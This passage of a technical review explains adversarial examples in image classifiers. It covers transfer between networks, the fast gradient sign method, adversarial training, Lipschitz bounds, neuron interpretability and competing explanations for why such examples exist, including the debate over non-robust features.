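Examples made for the network with layers of 200 units caused 20.3% error on the one with layers of 100, but only 6.6% in the other direction. The autoencoder was the hardest to fool with other models' examples, and those from the two networks with hidden layers caused at most 2.7% error on it. The examples that transferred best to the networks with hidden layers came from the linear model with extreme weight decay, and caused about 48% error on one and 47% on the other. Those examples also had the largest perturbations, at 0.14, which probably explains some of the effect.

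All six models had trained on the same 60,000 digits, which could have given them the same weaknesses. For a stricter test, Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves of 30,000 and trained three new networks. Networks A and B trained on the first half, and network C trained on the second. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. This time the attack altered images from the test set, which none of the networks had trained on. The percentages below are error rates.

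| Images | Distortion | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
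| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

With the changes at their original size, examples made for A caused C to misread only 5.9% of the digits. That is more than double the error from noise of the same size, but it would be a poor attack. The method is designed to find the smallest change that works, so it leaves each image just past the point where A's answer changes. C's answer changes at a slightly different point, which most of the images don't reach.

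Enlarging the perturbations to 0.1 without changing their direction raised C's error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. The direction that fools A therefore also tends to fool a network that has never seen any of A's training images. The paper describes the enlargement as 40%, but 0.1 is about 67% more than 0.06. The mistake may come from using 0.1 as the base, since 0.06 is 40% less than 0.1.

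These tests covered only small MNIST models without convolutional layers, which most image networks use. Szegedy and colleagues had no transfer figures for AlexNet. Still, the split-data test went further than the surrogate attack of Biggio and colleagues, because network A was trained without C's answers or data. In the earlier attack, the attacker had labels from the target to train on.

### A first trial of adversarial training

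A network misclassifies adversarial examples, so adding them to its training data with the correct labels might improve it. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones made to fool the current network, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training images.

The network's test error fell below 1.2%. With weight decay alone, a network of this size had an error of about 1.6%, and careful use of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered that to around 1.3%. The gain appeared only when the researchers also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the altered values. Altered values at the higher layers seemed to help more than altered images did.

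All three figures measure errors on ordinary digits. They show that adversarial examples can be useful for training, but not that the finished network was harder to attack. Shalizi wrote in 2014 that it was unclear whether the training had merely moved the adversarial examples elsewhere.

### How far each layer can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the instability in the network's weights. A perturbation enters at the first layer, and each layer may enlarge or shrink it. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between any two inputs. If the constant is 3, inputs that are 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 0.3 apart.

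For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, this limit is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The step that follows in AlexNet replaces negative numbers with zero, and it can bring two values closer together but never push them further apart. The same goes for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region. An upper bound for a stack of such layers is therefore the product of the bounds for the weight matrices:

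‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖, where L = L₁ × L₂ × … × L₈

Here φ(x) is the network's output before the softmax. Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, which does not rule out a tiny change to the image causing an enormous change in the output.

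But a network could have a huge bound and no adversarial examples within a given distance. To grow by the full factor across all eight layers, a perturbation would have to leave each layer in exactly the direction that the next one stretches most, which may not happen. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Each layer has a bound of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every distance unchanged.

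A small bound, on the other hand, would guarantee that small perturbations cannot change the label. Take an image for which the highest score before the softmax leads the second highest by 10. The smallest output change that closes this gap lowers the first score by 5 and raises the second by 5, a distance of about 7.1. A perturbation r therefore cannot change the label if L‖r‖ is below 7.1. If L were 2, no perturbation with an L2 size under about 3.5 could change the label, whatever the attack method. With L at 790,000, the guarantee covers only perturbations smaller than 0.000009, while moving one pixel value by a single brightness level is a change of about 0.004.

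Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising large bounds during training, which would bring a network closer to a useful guarantee. They acknowledged that the bounds did not explain transferability. A large L means that a network can be unstable in some direction, but not that two networks trained on different data should be unstable in the same direction.

### Single units and random directions

The paper's title uses the plural "properties" because the paper also reported a second finding, about what the individual units inside a network represent. A unit, or neuron, outputs one number for each input. Researchers commonly interpreted a unit by looking for what the images that produced its highest outputs had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for units in AlexNet and in an MNIST network, then repeated it for random directions, or random weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer.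 One AlexNet unit responded most to white flowers, and one random direction responded most to dogs with brown heads. The random directions looked just as meaningful as the units, so they concluded that the information lies in the layer's whole space of outputs rather than in single units.

They judged the images by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, quoted the claim and tested it quantitatively. They used images in which people had marked the areas showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, parts and objects. For each of 256 units in a late layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, they found the image regions where the unit was most active and measured how well these overlapped with each concept. Then they rotated the layer's outputs at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. The number of distinct concepts that matched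 an axis fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

This is strong evidence against the 2013 claim for that layer. A list of concepts chosen by people will miss some of what units detect, but this limitation applies equally to the original units and the rotated axes. The result does not affect the finding about adversarial examples. As Bau and colleagues note, the next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs stay exactly the same. An image that fools the original network therefore also fools the rotated one.

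The answer may depend on where in a network one looks. Godfrey and colleagues' *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation test on newer image networks, a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt. Rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units at points with no activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit separately. That makes sense, because this step encourages the network to represent something meaningful in each unit. Without it, the axes defined by the units are much like any other set of axes.

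In language models, doubts about single neurons also grew because many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which in this setting are extra networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a longer list of cleaner features. Several studies in 2026 questioned whether the autoencoders are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with those learned features.

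*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the boldest case for neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He also retrained an older image network, InceptionV1, with a modernised design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single job.

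A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic based on its inputs, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

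In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more cautious than the essay and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that a few strong activations account for most of these neurons' effect on the output. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, or piece of text, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is readable on its own, the computation may therefore involve too many neurons to follow.

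The 2013 question was whether single units are more meaningful than random directions, and none of these counts answers it alone. A finding that 90% of neurons have one main function would contradict Szegedy and colleagues only if random directions in the same layer did worse on the same test. Bau and colleagues made that comparison for AlexNet, and the single units did clearly better.

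## The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues did not explain where their low-probability "pockets" of adversarial examples came from. Researchers mostly speculated that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues, with Szegedy as a co-author, argued instead that networks behave too much like linear models, and that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions. They used this argument to derive an attack that takes a single gradient computation.

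### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier with weights w gives an input x the score w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight, usually plus a constant. An attacker who adds a perturbation η changes the score to

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the shift is w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε, which is an L∞ limit. No term in the sum affects any other, so the attacker can maximise each one separately, raising the input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w), where "sign" replaces each weight with +1 or −1. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the whole shift is

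w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs. No other perturbation within the limit moves the score further. To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses every sign.

The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5, from −3 to 2. The classifier's probability for the class rises from 5% to 88%.

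A change of 0.5 is fairly large for inputs between −4 and 5, but an image has so many inputs that the changes can be far smaller. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, each input shifts the score by only 0.00007, but together they shift it by about 10.5. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a shift of that size can raise the probability of a class from 0.7% to 99.6%.

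Random noise mostly cancels out. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.03. The attacker's shift is √n times larger, which is about 388 times here. The table uses the same ε and weights for three image sizes.

| Image | Inputs (n) | Worst-case shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.055 | 0.002 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 55 |
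| 224 × 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 10.5 | 0.027 | 388 |

Later theory supports the comparison. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives the same square-root factor for linear classifiers when the perturbation is measured in the L2 norm. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that, in an example with 2,500 inputs, a linear classifier tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial change.

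Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear model responds to how closely a signal lines up with its weights, so a faint perturbation that lines up well can outweigh the panda or digit in the picture, which is a much stronger signal but lines up less well.

The shift's growth with n is weak evidence that larger inputs are more vulnerable. The table keeps the weights the same size as the image grows, and Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the ordinary score w·x would then grow with n as well. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested one set of pictures at several resolutions and found that higher resolution makes attacks easier, but it does not establish why.

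### One step along the sign of the gradient

A deep network is nonlinear as a whole, but its designers build it from parts that are close to linear because these are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Even the older sigmoid units train best on the nearly straight middle part of their S-shaped curve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that a perturbation designed for a linear model would also damage a network.

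To construct one, they treated the loss J as if it were linear near the image:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ

Here ∇ₓJ is the input gradient, and it plays the part that w played before. The worst perturbation within the limit is therefore

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. They named this the fast gradient sign method, and later papers usually shorten it to FGSM. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and makes one backward pass to get the slope at every pixel value. The attacker then discards the sizes of the slopes, keeps their signs, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A value with a slope of 3 and a value with a slope of 0.001 move equally far. Under an L∞ limit, moving the second one costs the attacker nothing, and it adds a little to the loss.

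The attack is untargeted. It fixes the size of the change in advance and uses whatever increase in loss one step produces, whereas the 2013 attack searched for the smallest change that worked.

FGSM is exact for a two-class linear model. For a network, its accuracy depends on how close the loss is to linear over a step of size ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more nonlinearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

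### The panda image

The best-known picture in the field comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labels a photograph "panda". After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the photograph looks the same, but the network labels it "gibbon". A radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the picture with the network's confidence in each label, 57.7% for "panda" and 99.3% for "gibbon".

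The value 0.007 applies to the numbers GoogLeNet receives after it converts the pixels, and is about one brightness level of an 8-bit image. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is 1/255, or 0.0039, so 0.007 would be nearly two levels. On a scale from −1 to 1, one level is 0.0078, so 0.007 is just under one level. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, also describes the change as smaller than one level, and so too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store.

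In the KDnuggets article *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow explains that the attack changed the 32-bit numbers fed to the network but not the 8-bit version used for publication. An attacker who could submit only ordinary image files could not have delivered this perturbation. The panda example is therefore better evidence of how GoogLeNet responds to its input than of the danger to a system that accepts uploaded photographs.

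In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) report that FGSM raised the ImageNet error rate of their own Inception v3 network from about 22% on unaltered photographs to 63–69% for ε between 2 and 32 brightness levels. Increasing ε sixteenfold hardly changed the error rate, whereas in a linear model it would shift the score sixteen times as far.

### Error rates on small images

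Goodfellow and colleagues took most of their measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The shallow softmax classifier in the table has a single layer of weights and is the multi-class version of the linear model above. The last column is each model's average confidence on the images it got wrong.

| Model | Images | ε | Error | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
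| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A perturbation with an ε of 0.25 is plainly visible on MNIST, and Tanay and Griffin call such changes "very perceptible by human observers". On the scaled L2 measure that Szegedy and colleagues used, changing every pixel by 0.25 makes a perturbation about four times as large as theirs, which had already reduced similar networks to zero accuracy. The fast gradient sign method is quicker but makes larger changes. The CIFAR-10 figure is on a different scale, because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

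The simplest test used logistic regression, a two-class linear model, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Extreme nonlinearity is an unlikely explanation for the errors of a linear model with so few parameters.

Each unit in the radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only near one point in the space of images, and its response fades in every direction from there. The network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean ones. On images of pure Gaussian noise, it never gave any digit a probability above one half, whereas the shallow softmax classifier did so for 59.8% of the images. These results fit the linear explanation, in which a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so the model becomes more confident even though it has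 less evidence to go on.

However, RBF units generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, and every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its own training images. They concluded that making a model easy to train is in tension with making it resist perturbation.

They also varied ε for a single image of an 8 and plotted the network's output for all ten digits. Once ε was large enough, the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of values. Adversarial examples along that line filled a continuous stretch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they occur in tiny, scattered pockets. In the KDnuggets article, Goodfellow describes the same exercise for a picture of a car, with a perturbation scaled from −10 to +10 times its size. Far from the original picture, the outputs before the softmax followed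 nearly straight lines.

### Adversarial training

The adversarial training of 2013 was too slow for extensive use, because it ran an optimiser for every image. With FGSM, a new adversarial example costs one extra backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore attack the network afresh at each step of training, with the mixed loss

J̃ = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

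The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the loss on an FGSM example made against the current weights, with the correct label unchanged. α sets the balance between them. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls this the first adversarial training method, which is accurate if the 2013 trial is excluded.

For logistic regression, one can write out what the second term does. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let b be the constant in the score, and let ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), and the loss under the worst perturbation is

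ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, equal to mn. (The formula in the paper multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y as well, which is right for only one of the two classes.) The attack takes ε‖w‖₁ off the margin by which the model is right. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2 and the margin is 1, the loss rises from 0.31 to 1.31. If the margin is 12, the loss stays close to zero. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, penalises large weights however comfortable the margin is.

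This has limited benefit for a linear model, which cannot keep its output steady around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. A network with a hidden layer can in principle represent such a function, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

On MNIST, adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. As far as Goodfellow and colleagues knew, that was the best result for a feedforward network given no information about which pixels are neighbours. The error on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network made a mistake, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%.

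They also swapped examples between the two networks. Examples made for the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, and those made for the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the original. Perturbing the hidden layers, which had helped most in 2013, worked less well here because units with no upper limit on their output produced larger numbers, which made a perturbation of fixed size matter less.

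The fall to 17.9% applies only to the one-step attack, and later tests showed that it implies little about stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on examples from a one-step variant that pushes each image towards the label the network considers least likely. At an ε of 16 brightness levels, this training raised accuracy against the variant from 29.5% to 73.9%. Against an attack that repeats the step many times within the same limit, accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without this training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, likewise found that MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 had no resistance to multi-step attacks, and that training on multi-step examples worked better.

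Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can reduce the second term of the mixed loss by becoming robust, or by developing a loss surface that bends so sharply near each image that the gradient there is a poor guide to where the loss is high. In the second case, FGSM produces weak examples, so the training loss falls even though strong examples still exist nearby.

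Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this with an attack that takes a small random step out of the curved region before computing the gradient. One of their adversarially trained MNIST networks had an error rate of 4.3% under plain FGSM and 40.6% with the random step added. Examples transferred from undefended networks also caused more errors in most of the trained networks than FGSM examples made with the trained networks' own gradients. They saw a hint of this in the 2014 figures, where the trained network had a slightly higher error rate on transferred examples (19.6%) than on examples made with its own gradient (17.9%).

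A second distortion, label leaking, was small for the 2014 MNIST network. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. On ImageNet, this made accuracy higher on FGSM examples than on clean photographs. When Kurakin and colleagues rechecked the MNIST network, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits.

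One-step training remains attractive because it takes little computation, but it still fails in a similar way. *SORA* (2026) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which resistance to multi-step attacks drops to 0% within a few passes through the training data while resistance to FGSM rises quickly.

### Why models agree on the wrong label

The linear account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation raises a second model's loss whenever it has a positive dot product with that model's gradient, so it does not need to match the gradient closely. That could explain why the second model also makes a mistake, but not why the two models often choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier's weights are similar when it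 is trained on different subsets of the data, so the networks should share its mistakes.

To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0% of the time. Those figures depend heavily on how often each model was wrong. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

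As the hypothesis predicts, the linear model agreed with the deep network more often than the RBF network did. But the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is also high, since a model choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues answer that the RBF network must have a strong linear component of its own, because it also matched the softmax classifier's mistakes 53.6% of the time. This explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it counts a nonlinear model's agreement as further evidence of linearity. Some digits also look alike, so any two reasonable models might confuse a damaged 4 with a 9. The paper claims only that linear behaviour is a major cause of shared mistakes, but not the only one.

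A second prediction was that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the image it is added to. Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbations on some digits and added them to others. The maxout network misclassified 47.2% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 93.0%. This error rate was about half that for perturbations computed for each digit individually, but still far above the rate on clean digits.

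### Remedies that failed

Training on noisy images did not protect networks against adversarial examples. A maxout network trained with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε had an error rate of 90.4%. The rate for a network trained without noise was 89.4%. Random noise rarely causes errors, so training on it provided very few difficult examples. Noise, like several other standard remedies, should have helped if adversarial examples came from quirks of individual networks or from too little variety in the training data.

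Penalising the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer also failed. Even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε that worked in adversarial training, kept the network from getting below 5% error on its training digits. Smaller coefficients let it train but did not improve its accuracy on new digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, would recognise an altered digit as unnatural. Their model had an error rate of 0.88% on unaltered digits but misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow adds that averaging a model's answers over several glimpses of the same image did not work either. He also did not accept detecting adversarial examples and refusing to classify them as a full solution, because a real adversary such as a spammer would still gain from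 inputs that the system declines to process.

Averaging over twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random seed, helped very little. FGSM examples aimed at the whole group gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and examples aimed at just one member still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%. Averaging would have largely cancelled out individual networks' quirks, so the members must share most of the weakness.

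## Other explanations of why adversarial examples exist

According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. The linear explanation is one of several candidates. A full explanation has to account for why a tiny perturbation is enough to change a network's label and why the same perturbation often fools a separately trained network. Most of the candidates explain the first fact, but the second, called transferability, is harder to explain.

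### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. Every interval contains a rational number, yet a number picked at random has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, there could be an adversarial example close to every image, even though ordinary test images are almost never adversarial.

The comparison cannot be exact, because a network's scores vary continuously, so any clear mistake fills at least a small ball around the image. The comparison could be read more loosely to mean that the pockets are small and scattered, but Goodfellow and colleagues found an unbroken stretch of wrong answers along the gradient direction, which is evidence against that too. Mistakes could still be rare, because a region can be broad in one direction and still fill a tiny share of all directions.

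Scattered pockets also don't explain transferability well, since there is little reason to expect two separately trained networks to share them. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) repeats a further objection by Tanay and Griffin, that the pocket account describes the mistakes without explaining why they occur.

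Barati and colleagues infer from an example with polynomials that training can make mistakes very improbable long before it shrinks the worst ones. The example has two training points, 0 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. One family of polynomials yields the classifier xⁿ − (1 − x)ⁿ, which is negative below one half and positive above it. A second family, the Chebyshev polynomials, also fits both points but oscillates between them, and agrees with the first classifier at most half the time. Adding equally spaced training points did not quickly remove the oscillation, but adding points at positions suited to the Chebyshev family did. They concede that this does not explain why adversarial examples transfer between different network architectures.

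### Linearity and tilted boundaries

The linear explanation assumes that the gradient at an image predicts the network's output well all the way to the adversarial example. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this assumption exactly. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so any straight line through image space splits into segments on which the network is linear. Their algorithm finds the ends of every segment.

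If the strict form of the assumption held, an image and its FGSM example would lie on the same segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many segments between them. On one of their two image collections, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit of distance as a random direction, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. A network could still be close to linear across many segments if their slopes were similar, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the path to the FGSM example, and found an average error above 250%.

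They conclude that they have falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation. They do show that the tangent at the image describes these networks poorly. But FGSM only needs the loss to rise overall along the chosen direction, and its high success rates show that it often does.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear segments over the same distance, which makes them more linear. This can still fit the 2014 theory that linearity causes adversarial examples, because that theory depends on many slopes adding up to a large shift, and a very linear function can be nearly flat.

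Tanay and Griffin disputed the linear explanation on different grounds. According to Barati and colleagues' summary of their argument, the explanation implies that every linear classifier has adversarial examples and that larger inputs make the problem worse. Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier without adversarial examples and found that larger inputs did not make the problem worse.

They proposed instead that adversarial examples exist because the boundary between two classes tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies close to the data. Suppose one class sits around −1 and the other around +1 on a horizontal axis, and no image strays noticeably from that axis. The boundary x₁ = 0 is at a distance of 1 from each class centre. The tilted boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 has the same test accuracy but passes within 0.1 of both centres. Consistent with this explanation,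 the linear models of 2013 were harder to fool when trained with stronger weight decay, which discourages coefficients as large as 10.

Several related papers hold that networks behave well on the "manifold" of natural images, the thin surface those images occupy, and fail just off it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* objects that Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. Tilting also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. If the tilt came from accidents of training, two networks would tilt in different directions, so something in the data must make them tilt the same way.

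### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, although people cannot see or make sense of them. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the network learns to use these as well. An attacker can then change the network's answer by altering the faint patterns without changing the visible object.

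For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

where E denotes the average over images. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

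An invented example with two inputs shows why a network would rely on an input that a small change can reverse. The first input averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The first input alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and the second alone 98%. The best classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, giving the score x₁ + 40x₂. A typical member of the positive class scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering its second input by 0.2 brings the score to −3 and flips the label, though this change is only a tenth of the distance between the class averages on the first input. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this model. As in Tanay and Griffin's account, the boundary lies close to the data along a direction of low variance, but here tilting the boundary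 this way improves accuracy.

Their first experiment removed fragile features from the training data. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same values for both images. A new network given ordinary training on the resulting images showed considerable resistance to attacks. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

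In the second, better-known experiment, the researchers took each training image, chose a wrong label, and added a small perturbation until an ordinary network gave the image that label. They then changed the recorded label to match, so a slightly altered image of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested that network on unaltered images with the correct labels.

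| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of those training images consistently pointed to a wrong label. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network could reach 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

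This account explains transferability better than the earlier ones. Two networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that alters those features misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

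### Replies to the mislabelled-image experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. The version with fixed wrong labels is less open to this objection, because the original object's robust features outweigh any faint traces and point to the wrong label.

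Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Like a standard targeted attack, the method lowered the target network's loss for a chosen wrong label, but it also kept the loss for the correct label low on ten other networks. The perturbation therefore had to exploit something peculiar to the target. The table compares this attack with a standard multi-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, both with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

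| Measurement | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal test images after training on the altered, relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement of the same network with the fixed wrong labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned to give the visible content the wrong labels it was paired with, and they learned nothing about real images from the perturbations.

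Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from data with no fragile features. The images were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorised almost all of 10,000 images, including the wrong labels. Its predictions then changed on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

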